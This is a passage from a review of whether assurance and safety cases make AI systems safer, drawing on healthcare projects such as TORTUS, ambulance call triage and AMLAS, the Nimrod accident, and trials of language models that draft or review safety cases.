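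The system layer is mostly missing from this work. Clinicians make the final decision, but Habli and colleagues note that the AI adds little if clinicians work out the right dose themselves, and that clinicians are not an independent check if they accept its advice without doing so. A safety case would have to cover the clinician and the AI together, and be updated as clinicians change how they use the AI. Festor and colleagues also left AMLAS's data and deployment stages for other work, and did not claim that the system was ready for patients.

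### Recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a safety case for using AI software in Wales to help detect cardiac arrests. The software, made by the Danish company Corti, listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible arrest. Operators fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests, and each minute's delay in defibrillation lowers the patient's chance of survival by about 10%.

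Earlier results show why the assurance case has to include the operator. On past calls from Denmark and Sweden, the software recognised cardiac arrests better and faster than operators had. It also outperformed operators in a later Danish randomised trial, but operators who received its alerts did not do significantly better than those without them. The trial did not investigate why. Sujan and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have made operators distrust the software, or that these operators already recognised so many arrests that they had little room to improve. Fewer alarms might solve the first problem, but the second would mean that the service did not need the software.

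The plan had three steps:

1. Analyse the hazards of the whole emergency call service, and argue that each risk is acceptable.
2. Turn the resulting safety requirements into specific requirements for the AI and its screen.
3. Test the software with operators in simulated calls, and measure how quickly they recognise an arrest, how quickly they act, how heavy their workload feels and what they think of the software.

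The researchers also planned to interview 15 to 20 ambulance service staff. Some callers speak Welsh, but there are few recordings of cardiac arrest calls in Welsh for the software to learn from. The developer would therefore have to argue separately that the software can handle those calls.

*Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) explains why the project stalled before testing. Corti needed recordings of Welsh emergency calls to adapt and test the software. A voice can identify a person, so the recordings could not be fully anonymous. Asking callers for permission could have distressed people who had just watched someone collapse. The law lets health services assume that patients consent to the use of their data for their own care, but testing software did not seem to count as care. Data protection officials discussed the problem informally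 but gave no formal advice.

Negotiations lasted more than 18 months and took up most of the two-year project. One proposal was to install the software on the ambulance service's computers, so that the recordings would stay there. Corti doubted this was feasible, and the arrangement could have made the ambulance service seem responsible for proving the product was safe. Neither organisation had done this kind of structured safety work before.

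The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* page reports that the team finished its interviews and started the safety case. It lists talks and the paper on data sharing, but no finished case or test results. The project's most useful finding is therefore that a team should settle its legal right to the data before it promises evidence that depends on that data.

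### What did healthcare developers think of AMLAS?

Laher and colleagues asked two companies how AMLAS compared with what they already did. Company A makes software that acts as the second reader of mammograms, alongside a human. Company B predicts which patients are most likely to need emergency care, so that its staff can coach them to look after their health. The researchers held three one-hour online workshops with each company and asked about every stage of AMLAS.

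| Subject | What the companies already did | What they did not do | What AMLAS lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Set targets for accuracy | Derive the targets from hazards | Advice on how understandable a model's answers should be |
| Data | Kept some data back for testing | Set safety requirements for the data | A clear place for drift |
| Training | Compared models and discussed trade-offs | Keep a development log for safety purposes | A demand to justify the chosen measure of accuracy |
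| Verification | Tested on unseen data | No difference reported | An explicit check for unfairness to groups of patients |
| Deployment | Company A fixed the model, monitored it and was preparing a clinical safety case | Fill in logs by hand, which they thought software should do | Enough on monitoring, and on the hospital's role |

The companies' targets show why the link to hazards matters. Company B wanted its model to have an area under the curve above 0.80. This means that when comparing a patient who will need emergency care with one who will not, the model gives the first a higher risk more than 80% of the time. The number of patients the model misses also depends on the risk threshold the company sets for offering help.

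Company B also wanted the model to miss no patients with extreme outcomes such as death. That is closer to a safety requirement, but no test can prove that a model will never miss such a patient.

Company A tests its model at each new hospital and adjusts it if necessary, which is a sensible precaution because hospitals differ. After using a hospital's data to adjust the model, though, the company needs other data from that hospital to test it independently, and Company B warned that extra data can be hard to get.

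Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare but needs additional guidance, including on when to involve clinicians. The evidence for this is limited: only two companies took part, employees of two health technology companies were among the authors, and the programme that developed AMLAS paid for the work. The companies said only that they could follow the method, and nobody checked whether following it would have revealed a fault in their products.

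### The AI Airlock

In 2024, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock, a test programme in which developers and regulators examine how existing rules apply to real products. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), 51 applicants competed for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products. Three went through practical tests, while experts discussed the other four only in workshops.

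The programme does not require a safety case, but some of its results are the kind of evidence that a safety case for a medical language model would need. The most detailed results concern TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Its intended purpose is to record what happened. If it adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it may influence treatment, which is outside that purpose.

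TORTUS has two safeguards. One, called the Shell, looks for invented content in the draft and removes it. The other, the context guardrail, screens any extra text that the clinician types in, and blocks instructions that would misuse the software. The developer tested both, and MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes these results:

| Measurement | Simulated data | Real consultations |
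|---|---|---|
| Passages outside the intended purpose, without the Shell | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Passages outside the intended purpose, with the Shell | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Effect of the context guardrail | Worked well against deliberate misuse | Little effect |

The context guardrail made little difference in practice because real clinicians rarely tried to misuse the software. The Shell removed about 86% of the out-of-scope passages in the simulation but only 55% in real consultations. A safety case that relied on the simulated result would have overstated the protection.

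The percentages also depend on what the developer counts. MHRA reports signs of out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. These figures fit the much smaller ones in the table. If a note had 17 passages, and each independently had a 2.9% chance of being out of scope, the share of notes with at least one such passage would be

1 − 0.971¹⁷ ≈ 39%.

If each passage has a 1.3% chance of containing the problem, a clinician who reads whole notes would encounter it in 20% of them, even with the safeguards on.

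Clinicians must check each note before they save it. Workshop participants expected them to check less carefully as they came to trust the software, and the MHRA concluded that human oversight can change over a product's life. Participants suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend on a note and how much they edit. These are weak signals of how carefully clinicians check, because a short review with no edits could also mean the note was good. Testing clinicians on simulated notes with deliberate mistakes would directly measure the share of mistakes they catch.

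Transcription errors also vary in severity, from getting the day of a patient's holiday wrong, which is harmless, to omitting a penicillin allergy, which could kill. Some experts wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee this accuracy themselves. Workshop participants favoured a measure that combines how often errors occur with how serious they are.

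A safety case for a scribe such as TORTUS could use this evidence as follows:

| Layer | Possible claim | Evidence from the Airlock | What the claim would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Clinicians catch dangerous mistakes in the notes | Experts' opinions | A study with deliberate mistakes |
| Development | The software rarely invents content | Tests on simulated and real consultations | Results by severity and by type of clinic |
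| Resilience | The safeguards still work after the language model changes | Results for the tested version | New tests before each update |
| Legal | The product belongs in the lowest risk class | The developer's own classification | A decision on how much out-of-scope content is acceptable |

### Controlling changes to a medical language model

NHS England brought a different product to the Airlock: Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to summarise the records of patients leaving hospital. NHS England tested a plan for controlling changes to the model's instructions, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring. Each kind of change has its own trigger, required evidence and human approval.

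The same measurements are used to monitor the product and to approve changes. They include how often the summary invents facts, whether the patient's record supports it and whether it is complete. The plan blocks any new version that misses a threshold. This is close to a dynamic safety case, but it covers only the product's performance, not the whole argument. MHRA also reports that grading the summaries with another language model is not enough on its own, and that clinicians need to calibrate the automatic scores.

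A product's purpose can also change gradually. The company Numan brought the workshop a weight-loss assistant that gives general advice on diet and habits. Participants thought this was ordinary wellness support, but they saw the product more as a medical device once it remembered a patient's history and explained blood test results. A safety case that a team updates one feature at a time could miss this change, because no single feature has to turn the product into a medical device. Somebody therefore has to review the features together periodically.

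Draft British regulations from 2026 would formally allow predetermined change control plans, but only for products that an approved body oversees. That condition would exclude Class I devices such as TORTUS, even though language models from outside suppliers can change the behaviour of those products too.

The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second phase and found that participants liked the programme but wanted clearer guidance. This is little evidence of whether the programme makes products safer. MHRA's *AI Airlock* page announced a third phase in October 2026, which focuses on monitoring after release and oversight throughout a product's life.

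### How do official checklists differ from arguments?

Governments and industry groups have mostly published checklists and other guidance for health AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) is for companies that use existing language models to build health products, such as chatbots that answer health questions. It doesn't cover medical devices, which need separate approval in Japan. The guide describes ten topics, including misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness, and gives a checklist for each of five phases of a product's life, from design to operation. Before release, the company decides whether to go ahead.

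Suppose a team tests a health chatbot on 20 simulated patients with chest pain, and the chatbot tells three of them to wait until Monday. The team could still truthfully tick a checklist item for testing emergencies. But in a safety case, the team would have to claim that the chatbot sends people with emergency symptoms to emergency care, and the three failures would contradict that claim. The team would also have to explain why 20 simulated patients are enough and why they resemble real users.

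A checklist is still useful, especially for a small company that has never considered some of the topics. For example, the Japanese guide advises start-ups without medical or legal staff to find outside advisers. A team can also turn each item into a claim and look for evidence. But a checklist cannot determine how good the evidence has to be, and the Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges that healthcare still lacks concrete criteria for how much safety is enough.

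*A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026) compares two other sets of guidance. One is voluntary and comes from the Coalition for Health AI, an American group of hospitals, companies and public agencies. The other comes from South Korea's science ministry. Seven evaluators scored each set on seven topics from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), then agreed on final scores.

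| Topic | American guide | South Korean guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage of the product's life | 4 | 5 |
| Practical tools | 4 | 3 |
| Governance | 3 | 5 |
| Range of people involved | 4 | 4 |
| Use in practice | 2 | 4 |
| Public access | 5 | 3 |

The seven topics don't cover whether developers have to explain why their evidence supports their conclusion. Guidance could therefore score 5 on all seven and still let a company approve the chatbot that told people with chest pain to wait. The study also assessed only the documents, not whether either set of guidance made any product safer.

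The American guide's model cards could help with the argument in an assurance case. These cards are short summaries of a product's intended use, training data, results for different patient groups and monitoring plan. The intended use would become the context of the top claim, and the results would become evidence. Vigeant and colleagues point out that a company could reuse much of the same information in South Korea's ethics impact assessment.

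The evaluators did not always agree, even with fixed scoring rules. Their agreement was 0.64 for the American guide and 0.47 for the South Korean one, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two evaluators gave the South Korean principles a 3, while five gave them a 5. Experts judging a whole safety case have a harder task and usually less exact rules, so they may well disagree more.

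### Who judged the cases, and did anyone measure harm?

The table includes the earlier hazard analysis of computer-aided diagnosis. In most of the studies, the people who produced the evidence also judged it.

| Study | System | Main layers | Evidence | Who judged it? | Patients' outcomes measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | AI Clinician for sepsis | Development, with hazards from the system layer | Past intensive care records | The researchers | No, only dangerous recommendations |
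| Sujan and colleagues | Recognition of cardiac arrest | System and development | Interviews; planned simulations | Nobody yet, as no finished case is public | No |
| Laher and colleagues | Mammogram reader and predictor of emergency care | Development | Workshops | The researchers and companies, who judged AMLAS and not a finished case | No |
| MHRA | TORTUS scribe | Development, resilience and legal | Simulated and real consultations | The developer, with conclusions by the regulator | No, only the content of notes |
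| MHRA | Safe Summarisation | Resilience | Monitoring and change plan | NHS England, with conclusions by the regulator | No, only the quality of summaries |
| Hagiwara and colleagues | Computer-aided diagnosis | System | Hazard analysis and 40 images | The researchers | No |

Data on outcomes are missing partly because measuring them takes so many patients. Suppose a trial compares calls with and without the cardiac arrest software's alerts, and the alerts raise survival from 8% to 9%. The trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group, or 24,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. For comparison, ambulance services across the United Kingdom try to resuscitate about 28,000 people a year.

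A trial that measures recognition, like the Danish one, is much more practical. If the alerts cut the share of missed arrests from 25% to 20%, about 1,100 patients in each group would be enough. The safety case would then need a separate claim that faster recognition saves lives, and the evidence on delayed defibrillation supports that claim.

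## What have other safety-critical industries learned about whether assurance cases work?

Nuclear operators, railways and defence contractors have written safety cases for decades, but researchers have rarely tested whether the practice helps. Around 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warned in *Safety Cases* that the empirical evidence for the practice's value is weak. All three work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began, so the warning comes from people who develop and teach the method.

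Assurance cases should be evaluated separately on whether they help people communicate, whether they expose defects, whether reviewers judge them consistently, and whether they reduce accidents, because success on one does not guarantee success on another. For example, a clear diagram could help a manufacturer and a hospital understand each other while both overlook the same hazard.

### Do they help people communicate?

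People who use assurance cases generally say that they work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and researchers, out of 45 invited. They had between 6 and 25 years' experience with cars, railways, medical devices or aircraft. Two were software developers, two were safety analysts, two assessed systems for a US federal agency, and three were researchers. After the interviews, they rated the importance of each benefit of assurance cases from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

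| Benefit | People who mentioned it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the safety argument | 7 | 3.86 |
| Thinking about safety more rigorously | 3 | 3.86 |
| Arguing for new kinds of system that no regulation covers yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Diagrams that are easy to understand | 4 | 3.14 |

One of the federal assessors said that a safety case lets the agency point to exactly where it sees a problem, so manufacturers better understand what it wants.

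The ratings are weak evidence. Averages of 3.86 and 3.71 are possible with seven replies but not with eight or nine, so two participants apparently did not rate the benefits. If so, the gap between the averages is one point from one person. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts and software safety events, where people probably like safety cases more than the average engineer does.

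Participants described seven difficulties and gave each an average rating above 3. The most important was finding their way around a large case, followed by keeping the case up to date when the software changes and needing special skill to write a convincing argument. The others were complex systems, doubts about how far to trust an argument, the freedom to leave things out, and incomplete information.

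A diagram is easy to read while it is small, but the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). Five of the nine participants advised combining diagrams with text and tables. One analyst draws only small pieces of an argument in GSN and explains in the surrounding text what each piece is for.

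Controlled experiments on how well people read GSN would be better evidence than opinions, but they seem to be very rare, if any exist. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) describes what may be the closest example, a university course with 18 master's students. They worked in groups of three on systems such as anti-lock brakes, and used a ready-made GSN pattern to turn their hazard analyses into safety arguments. The course had no comparison group working without the pattern, so it cannot show whether the pattern helped.

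A proper experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could put ten deliberate mistakes into a safety argument, then give it to one group as a diagram and to another as plain text. If readers of the text found five mistakes on average and readers of the diagram found six, with a standard deviation of two in each group, the experiment would need about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 126 in total, fourteen times as many as Cheng and colleagues interviewed.

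### Do they expose defects? The Nimrod case

One safety analyst told Cheng and colleagues that writing an argument down makes people notice their assumptions and ask whether they have evidence for them. That is plausible, but it depends on people wanting to know the answer. The best-known case in which people apparently did not want to know is that of the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

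The surveillance aircraft caught fire soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for decades. Between 2001 and 2005 the aircraft's manufacturer had written a safety case that should have found it. Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, identified several failures:

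- The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.
- When the authors handed the case over, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified". They did not make this clear to the customer.
- An independent adviser endorsed the work without checking it properly.
- Official policy explained what a safety case was for, but gave little practical guidance on how to build one.

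Hawkins recounts that Haddon-Cave concluded the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case's preparers had used proper skill and care. This cannot be proved, but it is reasonable because both the fuel and the hot pipe could have been found. Haddon-Cave condemned this safety case because a good one could have saved the crew, so his conclusion is also a qualified endorsement of safety cases.

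### Does writing a case invite confirmation bias?

Leveson, who developed STPA, argues more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe may be especially prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. The danger grows if they write the case after the design is finished, when acting on a serious objection would be expensive.

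The Nimrod example supports part of this criticism. The belief that the aircraft was safe came first, and the safety case became paperwork to confirm it. But the engineers also had not finished collecting evidence about some hazards, which is a different failure from misreading it. A team equally sure of the aircraft's safety could have rushed through a checklist and missed the same pipe.

The accident therefore shows that requiring people to write a safety case does not protect them from confirmation bias. The review could not establish whether writing one makes the bias worse, because it had no similar aircraft, assessed in another way, to compare with the Nimrod. The bias is probably common, since English health organisations also often wrote their safety cases late, to confirm decisions they had already made.

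An experiment could test whether bad assurance cases result from how people frame the task or from a lack of time and skill. Researchers could give several teams the same system with known faults, and ask half of them to argue that it is safe and the other half to argue that it is dangerous. Framing would matter if the second group found many more faults. If both groups found about the same number, a lack of time and skill would be the more likely cause.

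### Looking for reasons to doubt a claim

Hawkins thinks that a better process would help more than new notations or software, and proposes six stages:

1. Write one level of the argument about how the design controls the risks.
2. Look for reasons why that level might be wrong.
3. Decide how to deal with each reason.
4. Make the necessary changes to the argument or the system.
5. Have independent reviewers examine the case.
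6. Monitor the system in use and update the case.

The author goes through stages 2 to 4 for each level before writing the next. In the insulin pump example, the author would look for missing hazards, such as electric shock, before anyone spends months collecting evidence for the other branches.

Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*, and GSN now has symbols for defeaters. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds. A *rebuttal* is an argument that the claim is false, and an *undercutting* defeater is a fact that weakens the support for it. For example, a team might claim that the scan aid misses at most 1% of diseased cases because it missed none in a test of 299. A rebuttal might be that another hospital found five misses in 100 cases. An undercutting defeater might be that the developers had trained the model on some of the 299 scans. The rebuttal suggests that the model needs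 work, while the undercutting defeater means that the team still does not know how good the model is and needs a new test.

Authors are badly placed to find defeaters for their own arguments, because whatever kept them from seeing a hazard may also keep them from seeing the objection. Outside reviewers should do better. A widely used review method has four steps: understand the argument, check the notation, check that the author has written down enough to follow the reasoning, and then attack the argument. But Yu and colleagues explain that reviewers often have to extract the argument from hundreds of pages first, which can lead them to comment mainly on presentation and never reach the last step.

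The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. Reviewers also need time, access to the evidence and no reason to fear objecting. A hospital could check its reviewers by hiding a few mistakes in a copy of the case, such as a test report for the wrong scanner model, and counting how many they find.

These remedies are sensible and fairly cheap compared with an accident, but like the car industry's layered model, they rest mainly on engineers' experience. Hawkins illustrates the six stages with the insulin pump but does not test whether teams that follow them find more faults.

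### A broader assessment of an air traffic aid

Aviation researchers have tried a different way of finding defects. In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues, two of whom work at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, published a framework for assessing AI during development. The framework produces ratings with reasons and does not require a structured argument, so it can serve as an alternative to an assurance case or as a source of evidence for one.

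The framework covers ten performance areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability. Assessors rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and give it more than one rating if they are unsure. A design with an unacceptable area cannot move to the next stage of development. A design with tolerable areas can, if there are not too many of them and strengths elsewhere make up for them. This resembles the mix of fixed minimums and judgement that suits the scan aid.

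The assessment follows a seven-step cycle:

1. Set the objectives, the scope and the criteria for each area.
2. Describe the people, equipment and procedures.
3. List the conditions that can vary, from ordinary delays to system failures.
4. Build critical scenarios from those conditions.
5. Assess each area in the scenarios.
6. Evaluate the results together.
7. If they are too uncertain, improve the data or methods and assess again.

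Stroeve and colleagues applied it to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for Alicante Airport in Spain. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway, and the air traffic controller can follow or ignore the suggestion. In one scenario, the assistant calculates that a waiting aircraft has time to take off before the next one lands, and moves it to the front. The controller is distracted, misses the change, and clears the take-off late. By then the arriving aircraft is so close that its pilots have to abandon the landing.

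The researchers assessed seven areas and left out security and the two kinds of sustainability. The table gives one problem from each area, along with the researchers' advice.

| Area | Problem | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Controllers may not notice a wrong suggestion | Show how certain each suggestion is |
| Resilience | The model that predicts landing times learned from simulator data | Use data from real flights |
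| Human factors | Explanations sometimes arrive too late | Give them earlier |
| Accountability | Nobody has defined how to monitor risks in use | Develop a method |
| Responsibility | The developers' responsibilities are undefined | Define them |
| Liability | A controller may be liable after following bad advice | Define who is liable in each type of incident |
| Efficiency | Controllers find some suggestions too cautious | Reduce the caution |

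At the final design stage, responsibility and liability could still have been unacceptable. Safety, resilience, human factors and accountability were at least tolerable. The design and management teams accepted all the advice, which is good evidence that the assessment found problems they considered real while they could still fix them. Looking at the areas together also revealed conflicts. For example, adapting the suggestions to each controller's style might improve efficiency but complicate teamwork and increase the controller's legal risk.

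The framework's own contribution is less clear, because the findings came from established methods within it, including a HAZOP, interviews and eight simulator sessions with controllers. Stroeve and colleagues call the findings qualitative and did not compare the framework with any other approach. The most important safety question, how many wrong suggestions controllers would catch, also remains open. They recommend testing this by adding deliberately wrong suggestions to the simulation. The hospital needs the same measurement for its clinicians.

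Unlike the four layers, the framework has no area for how developers build the model. The weakness in the training data came up under resilience, but a test set that overlapped with the training data would not clearly fit under any area. The paper acknowledges that it could not show how the results would feed into learning assurance.

### Do reviewers reach the same verdict?

There is very little evidence on this question. In one small example, *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case for the part of Baidu's open-source self-driving software that predicts where vehicles and pedestrians will move. Two members of the team then rated it separately on nine criteria, from 1 (very high quality) to 5 (very low).

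The two raters' average scores were close, at 1.33 and 1.22, but they agreed less about where the weaknesses were. The rank correlation between their scores on the nine criteria was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ratings by two people of their own team's work are weak evidence of how independent assessors would behave.

The ratings are more useful as a warning about what reviewers look at. Most of the nine criteria concern clear wording and correct notation, so a case with weak content can still score well. One requirement behind this case is that predictions of an obstacle's position have an average error of no more than one millimetre, which is far beyond what anyone can achieve for a pedestrian about to cross a road. The case also assumes that the software has shown no erroneous behaviour, and it covers only three of the six AMLAS stages, leaving out data,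 learning and verification.

To measure how consistently assessors judge assurance cases, researchers would have to give several independent assessors the same complete cases, some with known faults, and ask each to approve or reject them.

### Can language models write or review a case?

Writing a large assurance case by hand can take months, so researchers have started to test whether language models can do it. Odu and colleagues used a case they had written by hand as the reference answer and asked GPT-4o to produce its own version. In one experiment, they gave it a template for the argument, the rules of GSN, a worked example and information about the software. In the other, they gave it only a short request. They ran each experiment five times.

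| Average similarity to the human case (1 = identical) | With detailed information | With a short request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Overlap of words and phrases (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

These figures measure similarity to the handwritten case, not error. An exact match of 0.39 does not mean that 61% of the generated case was wrong, because a correct claim in different words would not match. A perfect score would require GPT-4o to copy the handwritten case, including the one-millimetre target. The detailed prompt also included material from the handwritten case, so the higher scores partly reflect the model's ability to fill in a template. *Trusta* (2023) had used similar measures on 57 assurance case fragments from seven fields and found average similarities mostly between 50% and 80%.

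Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four human-written assurance cases, including one for a patient-controlled analgesia pump. They varied the prompts and repeated the runs, which produced 960 reviews, some of them helpful. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the pump's case gave no evidence or further argument for the claim that the makers had dealt with overinfusion, and suggested adding test results and a hazard analysis.

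All four models also made mistakes. They sometimes referred to parts of a diagram that did not exist, or failed to list all the duplicated parts when the prompt asked for them. Yu and colleagues had one person rate the coherence of each review from 1 (totally coherent) to 5 (incoherent), rather than counting these errors. When the prompts included step-by-step instructions, three models usually scored about 2 and GPT-4o about 3.

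The models' scores for how good a case was rarely agreed. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 (0 means no better than chance), depending on the prompt and the topic of the review. This measure treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5, so it may exaggerate the disagreement. Still, a manufacturer could have got a better score by choosing another model.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), written for NASA, surveys 14 works on the subject. Eight described a test of whether such uses work, and none showed that a model could handle a full safety argument. In one test, researchers had a model look for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters on a human-made list. Graydon and Lehman point out that models may have seen such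 published examples in training, and that small academic examples leave out much of what real certification requires. Comparing a model's answers with a human list also fails to count any dangers the model finds that people missed.

All of these tests used models from early 2025 or before. Current models are far more capable, so the results are little evidence of how well current models would do. A better model would still need facts that may not be in any document, such as how tired the night staff are.

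Automating assurance cases could also remove the most useful part of the work. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes people who write good cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. Habli and colleagues similarly suggest that working on a safety case manually may help engineers understand their system better. If so, a hospital that had a model write its case could end up with a better document but staff who know less about the dangers.

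It seems safer to let people work out the argument first, then use a model to look for contradictions, missing evidence and defeaters. A false objection wastes some time, whereas an invented piece of evidence could hide a hazard. Researchers could measure how well this works by planting faults in real cases, then counting the faults each model finds and the false objections it raises. They should give human reviewers the same cases, to compare the models with the people who would otherwise do the job.

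### Do assurance cases reduce accidents?

No study seems to have shown that assurance cases work, for infusion pumps or in any other field. Habli and colleagues describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The main earlier review, from 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews.

Safety cases may still be useful despite the lack of evidence. Habli and colleagues note that few safety activities have good evidence behind them, because their effects are so hard to measure. But a company could spend the money for a safety case on something else, such as more testing. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with the alternatives, and to explain how a case is supposed to make a system safer so that others can check each step.

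One proposed study of aircraft software would compare three approaches: a safety case in GSN, a log showing that the risk from every hazard is low or tolerable, and the documents that the software standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to compare how well engineers understood and controlled the software's contribution to hazards under each approach. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

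How much an assurance case helps may depend on how new the system is. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for well-understood software, such as ordinary wheel-braking software, but could reduce the number of safety-related events for software that steers an aircraft on the ground without a pilot. If this is right, AI is one of the areas where safety cases should help most. They add that too much rigour could do harm, because formal mathematical notation makes it harder for specialists in different fields to talk to each other.

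They acknowledge that the study would be expensive and that it is unclear whether industry would pay for it. No published study seems to have made this comparison since. An effect would also be hard to detect because safety events are rare. Suppose the software in one group of aircraft causes 20 safety events in five years, and the software in an equally large group with safety cases causes 15. This difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction, researchers would need groups large enough to expect about 220 events without safety cases and 165 with them.

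Case studies inside companies are more practical, and Habli and colleagues recommend them as a realistic start. An observer could record each contradiction that engineers find while writing a safety case, then check whether it led to a design change. This would not measure how many accidents were prevented, but a safety case that never changes a design, a procedure or a release decision is unlikely to prevent any.
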